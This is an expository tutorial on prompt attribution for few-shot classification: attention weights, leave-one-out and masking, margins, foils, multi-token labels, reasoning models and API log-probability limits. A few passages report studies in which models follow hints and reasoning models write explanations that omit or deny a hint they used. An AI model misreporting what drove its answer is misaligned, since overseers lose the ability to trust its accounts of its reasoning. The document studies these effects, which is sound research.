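# Which parts of a few-shot prompt drive a language model's prediction: attribution by attention and by counterfactual change

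## Few-shot prompts and the question of what drives the answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples of a task followed by a new case, laid out so that the next token should be the answer to the new case. Prompt attribution is the attempt to find which parts of the prompt raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer.

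### How a prompt makes a classifier

Few-shot prompting became a standard technique with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples of a task, as many as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens, without changing its weights. For tasks with fixed options, they compared the likelihoods the model gave to each option as the continuation of the prompt. For two-way decisions, they named the options with words such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1. This turns a next-token predictor into a classifier, whose answer is the label word with the highest probability.

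It is less clear how the examples help the model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training, while Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Some of the benefit has little to do with the task's content. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, the model must give the last word of a passage, but a prompt without examples doesn't show that the answer must be exactly one word. With a fill-in-the-blank format, GPT-3 got 72.5% right after one example and 86.4% after several. The extra examples probably helped by making the format clear.

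Because a model's weights stay fixed, any difference between the probabilities it gives for two prompts can be attributed to differences in their text, apart from small numerical noise.

Here is a small prompt to work with. The first four lines are demonstrations, D1 to D4, and the last line is the query.

```
The cake was light and fresh → foo
Our order arrived cold → bar
A warm welcome and a great view → foo
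The room smelled of damp → bar
The staff ignored us all evening →
```

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies three models of three to four billion weights, using prompts that list sentences, arrows and made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". It scores each prompt by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Suppose the right label is "bar", and a model gives "bar" a probability of 0.72 as the next token and "foo" 0.18. The margin is then ln(0.72/0.18), or about 1.39 nats.

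The labels are nonsense words because a model could probably label the query with no demonstrations if they were "good" and "bad". Nothing in training ties "bar" to complaints about restaurants, so that link has to come from the prompt. The knowledge that being ignored all evening is unpleasant still comes from training.

The names for the parts of a prompt come up constantly:

| Part | In the example |
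|---|---|
| Instruction | None here; it could be "Label each sentence foo or bar" |
| Demonstration input | "Our order arrived cold" |
| Label token | The "bar" that ends D2 |
| Template token | Each arrow and each line break |
| Query | "The staff ignored us all evening", followed by a last arrow |

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide prompts similarly in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. In their news-classification prompts, the template is "Article:" and "Answer:" with their line breaks. They also split the inputs into stopwords, such as punctuation and conjunctions, and content tokens, which are everything else.

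### From the prompt to the probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention to move information between tokens in one layer after another.

A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for every position in the prompt. At the start, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. Each layer then adds an update to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In GPT-3, it has 12,288 numbers per position and passes through 96 layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. In the example, the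 final position is the last arrow, so the demonstrations can contribute to "bar" only through the vector at that arrow.

Attention heads carry it there. (The other main component of a layer, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately.) From the residual stream, a head computes three shorter vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. This "query" is a piece of machinery and has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt. To update position $i$, the head compares the query vector there with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

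$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, $\sum_j a_{i,j} v_j$, passes the result through one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. The formula for the weights, called softmax, makes them positive and sum to one. If three positions have comparison scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight is a share of a fixed total, so a position's weight can fall because another position's score rises, even if its own score stays the same.

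The weights determine where a head takes information from and the values determine what it takes, which Elhage and colleagues stress are separate operations. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Gao and Gao studied, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,152 different sets of weights over the prompt at the last arrow alone. To speak of "the attention" to a word, one must therefore first decide which heads to count and how to combine them.

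Attention weights are also harder to interpret because, after the first layers, the vector at a position contains information from other tokens as well as its own. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this in BERT, an early transformer, in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. It usually remained the largest single contributor, and a linear map could still recover 93% of the tokens from the final layer.

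BERT's attention runs in both directions, so those percentages do not transfer directly to GPT-style models, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, but information mixes across positions in those models too. By the middle layers, the vector at the "bar" of D2 can also hold information from "Our order arrived cold", and Gao and Gao found that label positions store the class of the sentence before them. A head at the last arrow that puts a large weight on that "bar" may be collecting the label, the fact that a complaint came before it, or both.

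### Three questions in one word

An attribution method gives each part of a prompt a score, which should express how "important" that part was for the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines the task this way and lets a part be a document, a sentence or a word. Most of the confusion in this field comes from the word "important", which can refer to at least three questions.

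One question is where the model's attention heads put their weights, which is loosely described as what the model "looked at". Someone with access to the model's internals can read these weights directly.

Another question, a counterfactual one, is what would have changed the answer. We can test this by removing D2, or changing its label to "foo", and seeing how the 0.72 changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens, scoring each by how much its information adds to the probability of the response.

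Finally, a person can judge which example is relevant without running a model. Most readers would pick D2, since a cold order and inattentive staff are both failures of service.

The answers come apart in practice. Bai and colleagues let several models process a whole prompt as usual, then stopped the query from attending to the content tokens of the demonstrations. For Llama 33B, average accuracy slipped from 81.6% to 80.1%. When they deleted the same tokens from the prompt, it fell to 70.4%. The query barely needed to look at the content words, yet the words mattered, because by the time the query came to be processed other positions had already absorbed part of their information. Anyone who judged the content words by the query's attention to them would have missed this. (These figures average over many queries. Attribution in the sense used here concerns a single prediction, where the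 pattern could differ.)

Changing an irrelevant part of a prompt can alter the prediction, and changing a relevant part can leave it the same. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an effect that Niu and colleagues reported in 2025, in which any token that appears in the context becomes more probable, even when it has no bearing on the question. For example, putting "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in sharply raises the probability of "France". A similar effect may help explain why two nonsense words can take 0.90 of the probability in the running example, regardless of which one fits the query.

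A passage can also support the answer without affecting it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a software manual that correctly describes a function. If the model already learned about the function in training, deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, so the passage scores near zero. They compared rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning added some of the same knowledge to the weights. With four attribution methods on Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical.

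Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, since the passage does carry the knowledge behind the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead hold that when a model answers from what it learned in training, a good method should attribute the answer to no part of the context. The second view seems right for the counterfactual question, where a score near zero is the correct result. But the first view is a useful warning that we can't tell from a low score alone whether a part is irrelevant or its contribution was available elsewhere. In the running example, D2 could score low just because D4 also pairs a complaint with "bar".

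Part of this distinction has names in the literature. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution means finding sources that caused the model to produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the two by noting that if a different model had produced the same output, the corroborative sources would stay the same but the contributive sources might differ. That paper applied contributive attribution to training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to the prompt.

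### Faithful or merely convincing

An attribution can be convincing without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it; the judge would be better off with an explanation that looked odd.

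They argue that human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Yet researchers have often scored highlighted words by how closely they match words that human annotators marked, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that this measures plausibility. An attribution that highlights "ignored" in the query and "arrived cold" in D2 would score well on such a test however the model reached its answer. The test also fails when the model is wrong. If the model had answered "foo", no sensible annotator could mark words that justify the answer, even though something still caused the model to give it.

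Even if highlights help users make better decisions, that is poor evidence that they show what drove the model's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would quickly learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights would not show what drove those predictions.

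They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so there will always be inputs where it fails, and it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. There is still no agreed way to do that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls validation an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. Part of the difficulty is that "the model's reasoning process" is a vague phrase. It helps to specify which question an attribution is supposed to answer, since a faithful record of where the attention heads placed their weight can be a bad guide to what would have changed the label.

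### What an attribution is good for

The most straightforward use of attribution is repairing a prompt. Suppose the model had labelled the query "foo". D3 would be a likely cause, since "a warm welcome" is also about staff, and a good attribution would show whether it was responsible before anyone rewrote the other three demonstrations. In longer contexts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved question answering by using attribution scores to keep only the most relevant passages. They also used the scores to find text that an attacker had planted.

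Attribution can also show that a model relies on cues that are not evidence for the answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied hints such as "I believe the answer is B" and few-shot examples whose labels all point to one option. On questions that their two models got wrong without a hint, the models gave the suggested answer more than half the time when a hint came before the answer options, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Training the models to resist wrong hints reduced the influence of right hints about as much. A high attribution score on a hint would show that it influenced the answer, but deciding whether the model should have followed it requires judging the hint itself.

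A model's explanation of its answer often leaves out such influences. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a suggested answer shifted the output but the written reasoning never mentioned it, and others in which reasoning models demonstrably used a hint but generated text denying that they had seen it. Changing the prompt can test for an influence without relying on the model's explanation. In the running example, the model's explanation for choosing "bar" might well cite the rude staff. Moving D4 away from the end of the list would show whether the last label before the query contributed to that choice.

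## Choosing the output, the comparison and the unit

Moving D4 would change the model's output, but several numbers could represent that output, and whether D4 seems to matter can depend on which one we choose. Before running any attribution method, we have to choose the number to explain, the alternative label to compare the answer with, and the size of the prompt pieces to score.

### Four scales for one output

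In the running example, the model gives "bar" a probability of 0.72 and "foo" 0.18, which leaves a total of 0.10 for all other tokens.

| Output to explain | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Class-token probability | probability of "bar" as the next token | 0.72 |
| Probability renormalised over the labels | 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) | 0.80 |
| Log-probability | ln 0.72 | −0.33 |
| Margin | ln(0.72 / 0.18) = ln 4 | 1.39 nats |

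With two labels, the renormalised probability $p$ and the margin $m$ contain the same information, since $m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ (the log-odds) and $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. We can't recover the 0.72 from either, because both discard the 0.10 assigned to other words.

That loss can be useful. Suppose that without D2 the probability of "bar" is 0.60 and that of "foo" is 0.15. Removing D2 then lowers the class-token probability by 0.12 and the log-probability by 0.18, but leaves the renormalised probability at 0.80 and the margin at 1.39. D2 made the model more likely to answer with one of the two labels, but did not favour "bar" over "foo". If the attribution is meant to explain why the model chose "bar" over "foo", D2 should score zero.

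Differences in probability are also misleading near certainty. Removing one demonstration might lower the renormalised probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.95, while removing another lowers it from 0.50 to 0.47. Both differences are 0.03, but the log-odds fall by 0.95 in the first case, where the odds drop from 49 to 1 to 19 to 1, and by only 0.12 in the second. A probability can't go above one, so when several demonstrations already support the answer, another may raise its probability only slightly. Switching to log-probability doesn't help, because ln 0.98 and ln 0.95 also differ by just 0.03. Nearly all of the change in log-odds comes from the other label, whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

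The margin, by contrast, can exaggerate small changes in probability. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 changes the margin by 2.3 nats but makes no noticeable difference to anyone who uses the labels. It is therefore best to compute scores on the margin and report the two probabilities next to them.

The margin also equals the difference between the two labels' logits, the model's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, because each label's log-probability is its logit minus the same constant. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this difference to study mistakes by small models in the Qwen3 family. They kept only cases where it exceeded 1, which means the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the right one. They did this partly because running a model in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic can shift the difference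 by up to about 0.5. An attribution of a margin of 0.3 could therefore partly reflect rounding error.

### Choosing a foil

The rival label in a margin is called the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced this kind of comparison to the attribution of language-model predictions. Their example is the text "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to give the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. "From" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would support "crying" or "walking" just as well. When they scored each word's effect on the choice between "barking" and a foil, "dog" stood out when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when it was "walking".

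A contrastive score for part $i$ of the prompt is its score for the target label minus its score for the foil:

$$S_i^{\text{contrast}} = S_i(\text{target}) - S_i(\text{foil})$$

If $S_i$ is the drop in a label's log-probability when part $i$ is removed, the difference between the two labels' scores is exactly the drop in the margin. In the example above, removing D2 lowers the log-probability of "bar" by ln(0.72/0.60), or 0.18 nats, and that of "foo" by ln(0.18/0.15), also 0.18 nats. The margin doesn't change, so D2 helps explain why the model produced a label, but not why it produced "bar" rather than "foo".

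The subtraction makes sense only if both scores are on the same scale. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, give the same formula, but for two of their methods they first divide each label's vector of scores by its Euclidean norm. This rescaling can change which label a demonstration appears to favour. Suppose two demonstrations score 3 and 4 for the target and 1 and 0 for the foil. Plain subtraction gives 2 and 4, so both favour the target. After rescaling, the target scores are 0.6 and 0.8 and the foil scores are still 1 and 0, so the first demonstration gets −0.4 and appears to favour the foil. Applying the method to the margin itself is safer because it needs no subtraction afterwards.

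The experimental evidence that foils help people is modest. Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient-based scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. On items where GPT-2 was wrong, accuracy with contrastive scores was only 52%, close to chance. A better reason to use a foil is that a score computed without one mixes support for this label with support for any label.

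With two labels, the foil is simply the other one. With more, the choice changes the question. Suppose a news classifier gives "Business" 0.50, "Technology" 0.30, "World" 0.08 and "Sports" 0.02. The margin for "Business" is 0.51 nats against "Technology" and 3.22 against "Sports", and a demonstration about a phone maker's profits could matter a lot for the first comparison and little for the second. There are three sensible choices:

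- The runner-up, if the question is what kept the model from giving a different answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do this, including on a four-class news task.
- The correct label, if the model made a mistake. Tan and colleagues require a foil that would actually have put the model back on a correct path.
- All the other labels together, if no single rival is of special interest. Here the margin is ln(0.50/0.40), or 0.22 nats.

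One should choose the foil using the full prompt and keep the same foil for every altered prompt. If "World" becomes the runner-up after a removal and the foil is changed to "World", the margins before and after the removal measure different things.

Attribution results can stay fairly stable when the foil changes. For each of 12 mistakes, Tan and colleagues repeated the attribution with three other plausible foils, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the wrong answer stayed the same. But those tasks were open-ended, with many near-equivalent alternatives. Class labels are meant to differ in meaning, so changing the foil may well matter more in classification.

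### Tokens, labels or whole demonstrations

The unit of attribution can be a single token, a label, a whole demonstration, or a type of token averaged over a dataset. Someone deciding which example to rewrite needs a score for each demonstration. Labels have to be scored separately from their inputs to test whether a wrong label caused the error.

Many methods score tokens, so someone who wants demonstration scores has to combine them. Summing is the usual way, and it favours long demonstrations. Imagine a 40-token demonstration in which every token scores 0.02 nats, and a six-token one whose label scores 0.50 and whose other five tokens score 0.02 each:

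| Combined by | Long demonstration | Short demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The sum can be right, because if the 0.02s are real, the long demonstration did contribute more. But if they are mostly noise and the method gives only sizes without signs, as attention weights and gradient norms do, the noise adds up with every token. The maximum avoids this but misses evidence that is spread over a sentence. The mean lowers a demonstration's score if it contains filler.

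A few tokens can also distort the total. Tan and colleagues exclude the special marker at the start of the text from their normalisation because it often gets a very large score as an attention sink, a position where heads put attention they do not use elsewhere. In models that add no such marker, the first token in the running example would be the "The" of D1, and D1 could get the highest score because of its position rather than its content.

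Removing the whole demonstration and measuring the margin again avoids the choice of a combining rule. The result can differ from the sum of separate token removals in either direction. Suppose D2 helps only by pairing a complaint with "bar", and that this is worth 0.4 nats. Deleting the complaint destroys the pairing, and so does deleting the label, so each scores 0.4 and their sum counts the same contribution twice. If instead D2 had read "Our order arrived late and cold", deleting either adjective would leave a complaint in place. Both adjectives would then score near zero although together they matter. (How to remove text without breaking the prompt is a separate problem.)

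Averages over a dataset, such as Bai and colleagues' accuracy figures, describe a model or a prompt format. Tan and colleagues grouped scores by segment and found that, when the 1.7- and 4-billion-weight models made mistakes, the instruction tokens clearly counted against the wrong answer on average, but they did not in the 0.6-billion-weight model. Positive and negative scores can cancel in such averages. If label tokens raise the margin by 0.5 in half the cases and lower it by 0.5 in the other half, their mean effect is zero. Averaging separately over labels that match the prediction and labels that don't would reveal the effect.

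### Labels of several tokens

So far each label has been one token. The probability of a longer label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. For example, the probability of "not helpful" is the probability of "not" times the probability of "helpful" after "not". The label's log probability is the sum of these tokens' log probabilities.

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \ln P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

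Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<j}$ are the label's tokens before the $j$-th. Longer labels tend to have lower sums, so some researchers take the mean per token instead. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines its score as the sum but uses the mean in practice. Taking the mean is harmless when comparing the same text across altered prompts, because its length stays the same, but it can change which label scores highest when the labels differ in length. For example, a one-token label with probability 0.40 has a log-probability of −0.92. A two-token label with probabilities 0.30 and 0.95 has a sum of −1.26 and a mean of −0.63, so it scores lower than the one-token label by the sum but higher by the mean. Unless the classifier itself picks its answer by the mean, the sum is the better default because it is the log of the probability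 that the model writes the label.

Researchers often compare only the first token of each label, but this fails when labels begin with the same token. "Very good" and "very bad" share their first token, so the first-token margin between them is always zero. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) had this problem with free-form answers in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. On average, 9% of intermediate answers began with the same token as a different final answer, and the team discarded the affected cases. Anyone who controls the prompt can avoid the problem by choosing labels that are single, distinct tokens.

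### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. The label's probability then depends on which reasoning the model happened to sample. Writing $r$ for a possible chain of reasoning, the overall probability of label $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Removing D2 can change both factors, because it can change the reasoning the model writes and the label the model gives after a particular piece of reasoning.

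One option, which Wei and colleagues use in a method called AttriCoT, is to hold the reasoning fixed and measure only the second effect. AttriCoT divides the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units, deletes one unit at a time, and runs the model on the remaining text to get the log-probability of every later unit. A linear surrogate, a weighted sum fitted to these log-probabilities, then scores the influence of each unit on each later one. The method needs only about one run per unit because the model doesn't generate new text. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, deleting the units that AttriCoT ranked highest lowered the log-probabilities more than deleting those chosen by other methods that use similar amounts of compute.

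However, a fixed chain of reasoning can hide most of a demonstration's influence. If the reasoning contains "the second example labels a complaint bar, so this one is bar too", the answer follows from that sentence even when D2 is removed from the prompt, so D2 would score near zero for the answer. D2 would still score highly for that sentence, so the scores for the reasoning need to be checked too.

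Scalena and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is common. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced the model to answer and measured its confidence. In most cases a single sentence produced a sudden jump to the final answer, and later text barely changed it. Gemma 4 26B often reached that point after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. These were maths, logic and science problems that the models did not answer correctly without reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to sorting restaurant reviews. But if a model has settled on "bar" early in its reasoning, removing a demonstration while keeping all the text after that point will probably show little effect.

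The alternative is to let the model reason afresh from each altered prompt and average over many samples. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one chain of reasoning is not enough to support causal claims. They gave a 14-billion-weight reasoning model multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions where the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each chose one chain of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model gave the suggested answer more often, and the effect usually grew as they moved more sentences. Much of the hint's influence therefore passed through reasoning that never mentioned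 it.

The same procedure would work for a demonstration. One would sample reasoning with D2 in the prompt, move that reasoning into a prompt without D2, and measure how much of the effect remains. The averaged effect is the right measure of what would have changed the answer, because a user who deletes D2 also gets new reasoning. Holding the reasoning fixed suits the narrower question of why this particular text ended in this label.

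With an open model, one can read the label's probability after each sampled chain and average those probabilities, which is more precise than counting answers. The logarithm must be taken after averaging. If the probability of "bar" is 0.99 after one chain and 0.01 after another, the average probability is 0.50, and its log is −0.69, whereas the average of the two logs is −2.31.

Switching the reasoning off is simpler still, but it may change the behaviour under study. Tan and colleagues compared both settings on 21 mistakes by a small model. Their analysis gave the same result in 16 cases. In four, the model made a different mistake, and in one it never stopped generating.

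### When the interface hides the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all these numbers, but commercial interfaces often withhold them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers access to Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the settings that request log-probabilities as ignored. A request that includes these settings returns an ordinary answer with no error, so the omission is easy to miss. Claude 5 models also reason by default.

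Some of OpenAI's models reportedly provide log-probabilities, but the newest probably do not. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users reported in March 2026 that they could get log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The requests they showed had reasoning set to "none", and one error message they quoted states that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models says that the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models do not accept that setting.

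Even when log-probabilities are available, they may not be enough to compute a margin. Several of the models in the forum tests returned the log-probability of the token they wrote but failed when a user asked for two or more candidates, which leaves a value for "bar" but none for "foo". Another user, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever a fixed output format was on, which is the setting someone building a classifier would want.

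Without log-probabilities, one can send the same prompt many times and count the labels. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses this approach to measure the effect of text inserted into a model's reasoning, with 100 samples for each of 50 queries in each condition. Suppose 100 samples of the running example give 72 "bar", 18 "foo" and 10 other answers. The estimated margin is ln(72/18), and its standard error is roughly

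$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{72} + \tfrac{1}{18}} \approx 0.26 \text{ nats}$$

The standard error of the difference between two such prompts is about 0.37, so a demonstration has to shift the margin by about 0.73 nats before the change can be distinguished from chance at the 95% level. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the threshold falls to about 0.23. Counting sampled answers can find a demonstration that dominates the answer, but scoring every token this way would take a lot of compute.

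Sampling works worst when the model is nearly certain. If the probability of "bar" is 0.98, there is a 13% chance that 100 samples will all be "bar", which makes the estimated margin infinite. Adding half a count to each label keeps the estimate finite but adds no information. Reliably telling 0.98 from 0.95 takes about 600 samples per prompt.

The counts also depend on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, so they estimate the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. For a model that answers immediately, a temperature of 0.4 multiplies the margin by 2.5, which turns a renormalised probability of 0.80 into 0.97. At a temperature of 0, every sample should be the same, so the counts show only whether a change to the prompt flips the label.

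## Removing or replacing parts of the prompt

The most direct way to find out what drove an answer is to run the prompt, change one part of it, run it again and measure how much the output changed. There are many ways to change a part, and each measures a different effect.

### Leave-one-out scores

The basic version removes one part at a time. If $m(x)$ is the margin on the full prompt $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without part $i$, the leave-one-out score of that part is

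$$s_i = m(x) - m(x_{-i})$$

In the running example, the margin for "bar" over "foo" is 1.39 nats. Suppose removing D2 lowers it to 0.79 and removing D3 raises it to 1.79. Subtracting each new margin from the original gives D2 a score of 0.60, so it supported "bar", and D3 a score of −0.40, so it supported "foo". *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) does the same subtraction with the log-probability of a whole response.

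Some methods discard negative scores. Trinh and colleagues set them to zero and then check whether each passage gets at least an equal share of what remains. This suits their purpose of finding passages that support an answer, but in a few-shot prompt it would hide every demonstration that worked against the answer.

Scoring $n$ parts takes $n+1$ runs, so the four demonstrations need five. A transformer's keys and values at a position depend only on the text up to that position, so each run can reuse those computed before the removed part. Liu and colleagues calculate that this saves about half of the computation without changing the scores. They also reduce the number of runs by scoring whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences inside the highest-scoring ones. On a question-answering dataset, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. This shortcut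 is riskier for demonstrations, because a demonstration whose parts have opposite effects on the prediction may score near zero as a whole, and its parts would then never be scored.

If the interface returns only sampled text, the scores also contain sampling noise, because two calls with the same prompt can give different results, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) stress in *llmSHAP*. Every leave-one-out score is measured against the same full-prompt value, so an error in that value shifts all the scores by the same amount. If the estimated full-prompt margin is 0.3 nats too high, all four demonstrations will look 0.3 nats more helpful than they are. The full prompt should therefore be sampled more often than any of the altered ones.

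### Ways to change a part

| Change | In the running example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete text | Remove the line D2 | What would the model answer if D2 had never been there? |
| Mask from every later position | Leave "cold" in place but let no other position attend to it | What does the word contribute if everything else stays where it is? |
| Mask from the query only | Stop the last line from attending to "cold" | Does the query need to read this position directly? |
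| Replace with a neutral token | Put a mask or padding token in place of "cold" | What if the word were illegible? |
| Replace with a plausible alternative | "Our order arrived today → bar" | What does this word add to what its context implies? |
| Flip the label | "Our order arrived cold → foo" | What if this label were wrong? |
| Swap the sentence's class | "Our order arrived fresh → bar" | Does the model use the link between this sentence and its label? |

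Deletion removes a part completely, including any information that later positions would have taken from it. It is also what someone repairing a prompt would do. But it also moves everything after the deleted text to an earlier position, and it can change the balance or order of the labels. Without D2, the prompt has two "foo" labels and only one "bar", and without D4, the last label before the query is "foo". These changes could lower the margin even if the model did not use the complaint.

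Deletion can also break the format. When Bai and colleagues deleted the template tokens from their prompts, accuracy fell to 0% for every model and task. Putting back only the last token of the prompt restored accuracy to its original level. The models had probably lost the cue that a label should come next, so the 0% is weak evidence about whether they could still work out the right class. Tracking the total probability of the labels, which is 0.90 in the running example, makes this kind of failure easy to spot. If an edit cuts that total to 0.05, the margin compares two answers the model would hardly ever give.

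Masking avoids the shift in positions. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), the procedure for testing attribution scores leaves each token in place but alters the attention mask, which controls what each position can attend to, so that no position can attend to that token. If the mask applies in every layer, nothing about the token can reach the prediction, because attention is the only route between positions. What remains is a gap in the numbering of positions. (Some software may number only the unmasked tokens. The gap then closes, and masking a token is equivalent to deleting it.)

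Masking a token shifts the attention it would have received to the remaining tokens. In the earlier example of three positions with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The effect could be large if the masked token is an attention sink, as the first token of D1 may be in a model that adds no start marker. Deleting D1 instead at least moves the first token of D2 into the first position.

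A narrower mask hides a part only from the query. Bai and colleagues compared this mask with deletion, always leaving the label tokens visible. The mask has to apply to every position in the query's line, since otherwise information from the hidden part could reach the last arrow through the earlier words of the query. Even then, information that other demonstration positions have absorbed from the hidden part still reaches the query, so a low score is not evidence that the hidden words were irrelevant.

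Replacing a word with a neutral token keeps the length and positions the same, and hides the word from every other position. But no token is truly neutral. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment classifier labelled correctly with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space, lowered this to 0.890, a fall of 1.75 nats in log-odds.

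Replacing a word with a plausible one makes for a more natural prompt. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces a random 30% of the tokens at a time with predictions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. If the model's original next token becomes less probable, the replaced tokens' scores rise and the others fall. This repeats until the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores can all be replaced and the original prediction still ranks among the model's top three. In the paper's tests on six models of up to 6.7 billion weights, the scores were more faithful than those of seven other methods, and RoBERTa worked better than two other sources of replacement words. But when the context strongly implies a word, RoBERTa may put back the same word or a synonym, and the word will then score low however much the model relied on it. A replacement can also add new information. For example, one that produces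 "Our order arrived hot" adds a compliment, which would affect the prediction more than not knowing how the order arrived.

Flipping a demonstration's label is a larger change than removing the demonstration, because it replaces the original evidence with opposing evidence. If D2 adds 0.6 nats for "bar" and its flipped version adds 0.6 for "foo", the flip moves the margin by 1.2 nats, twice as much as a clean removal. The flip also changes the label balance from two of each to three "foo" and one "bar".

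Exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt keeps the counts equal and can separate the demonstrations' contribution from any bias the model has towards one label word. If the margin for "bar" is $e + b$, where $e$ comes from the demonstrations and $b$ is the bias towards "bar", an exchange that exactly reverses the evidence changes the margin to $-e + b$. For example, if the margin goes from 1.39 to −0.81 nats, $e$ is half the difference, 1.10 nats, and $b$ is half the sum, 0.29 nats. Any effect of the last label counts towards $e$, because that label changes too. On Gao and Gao's prompts, this exchange moved the margin by 4.9 to 7.2 nats, depending on the model.

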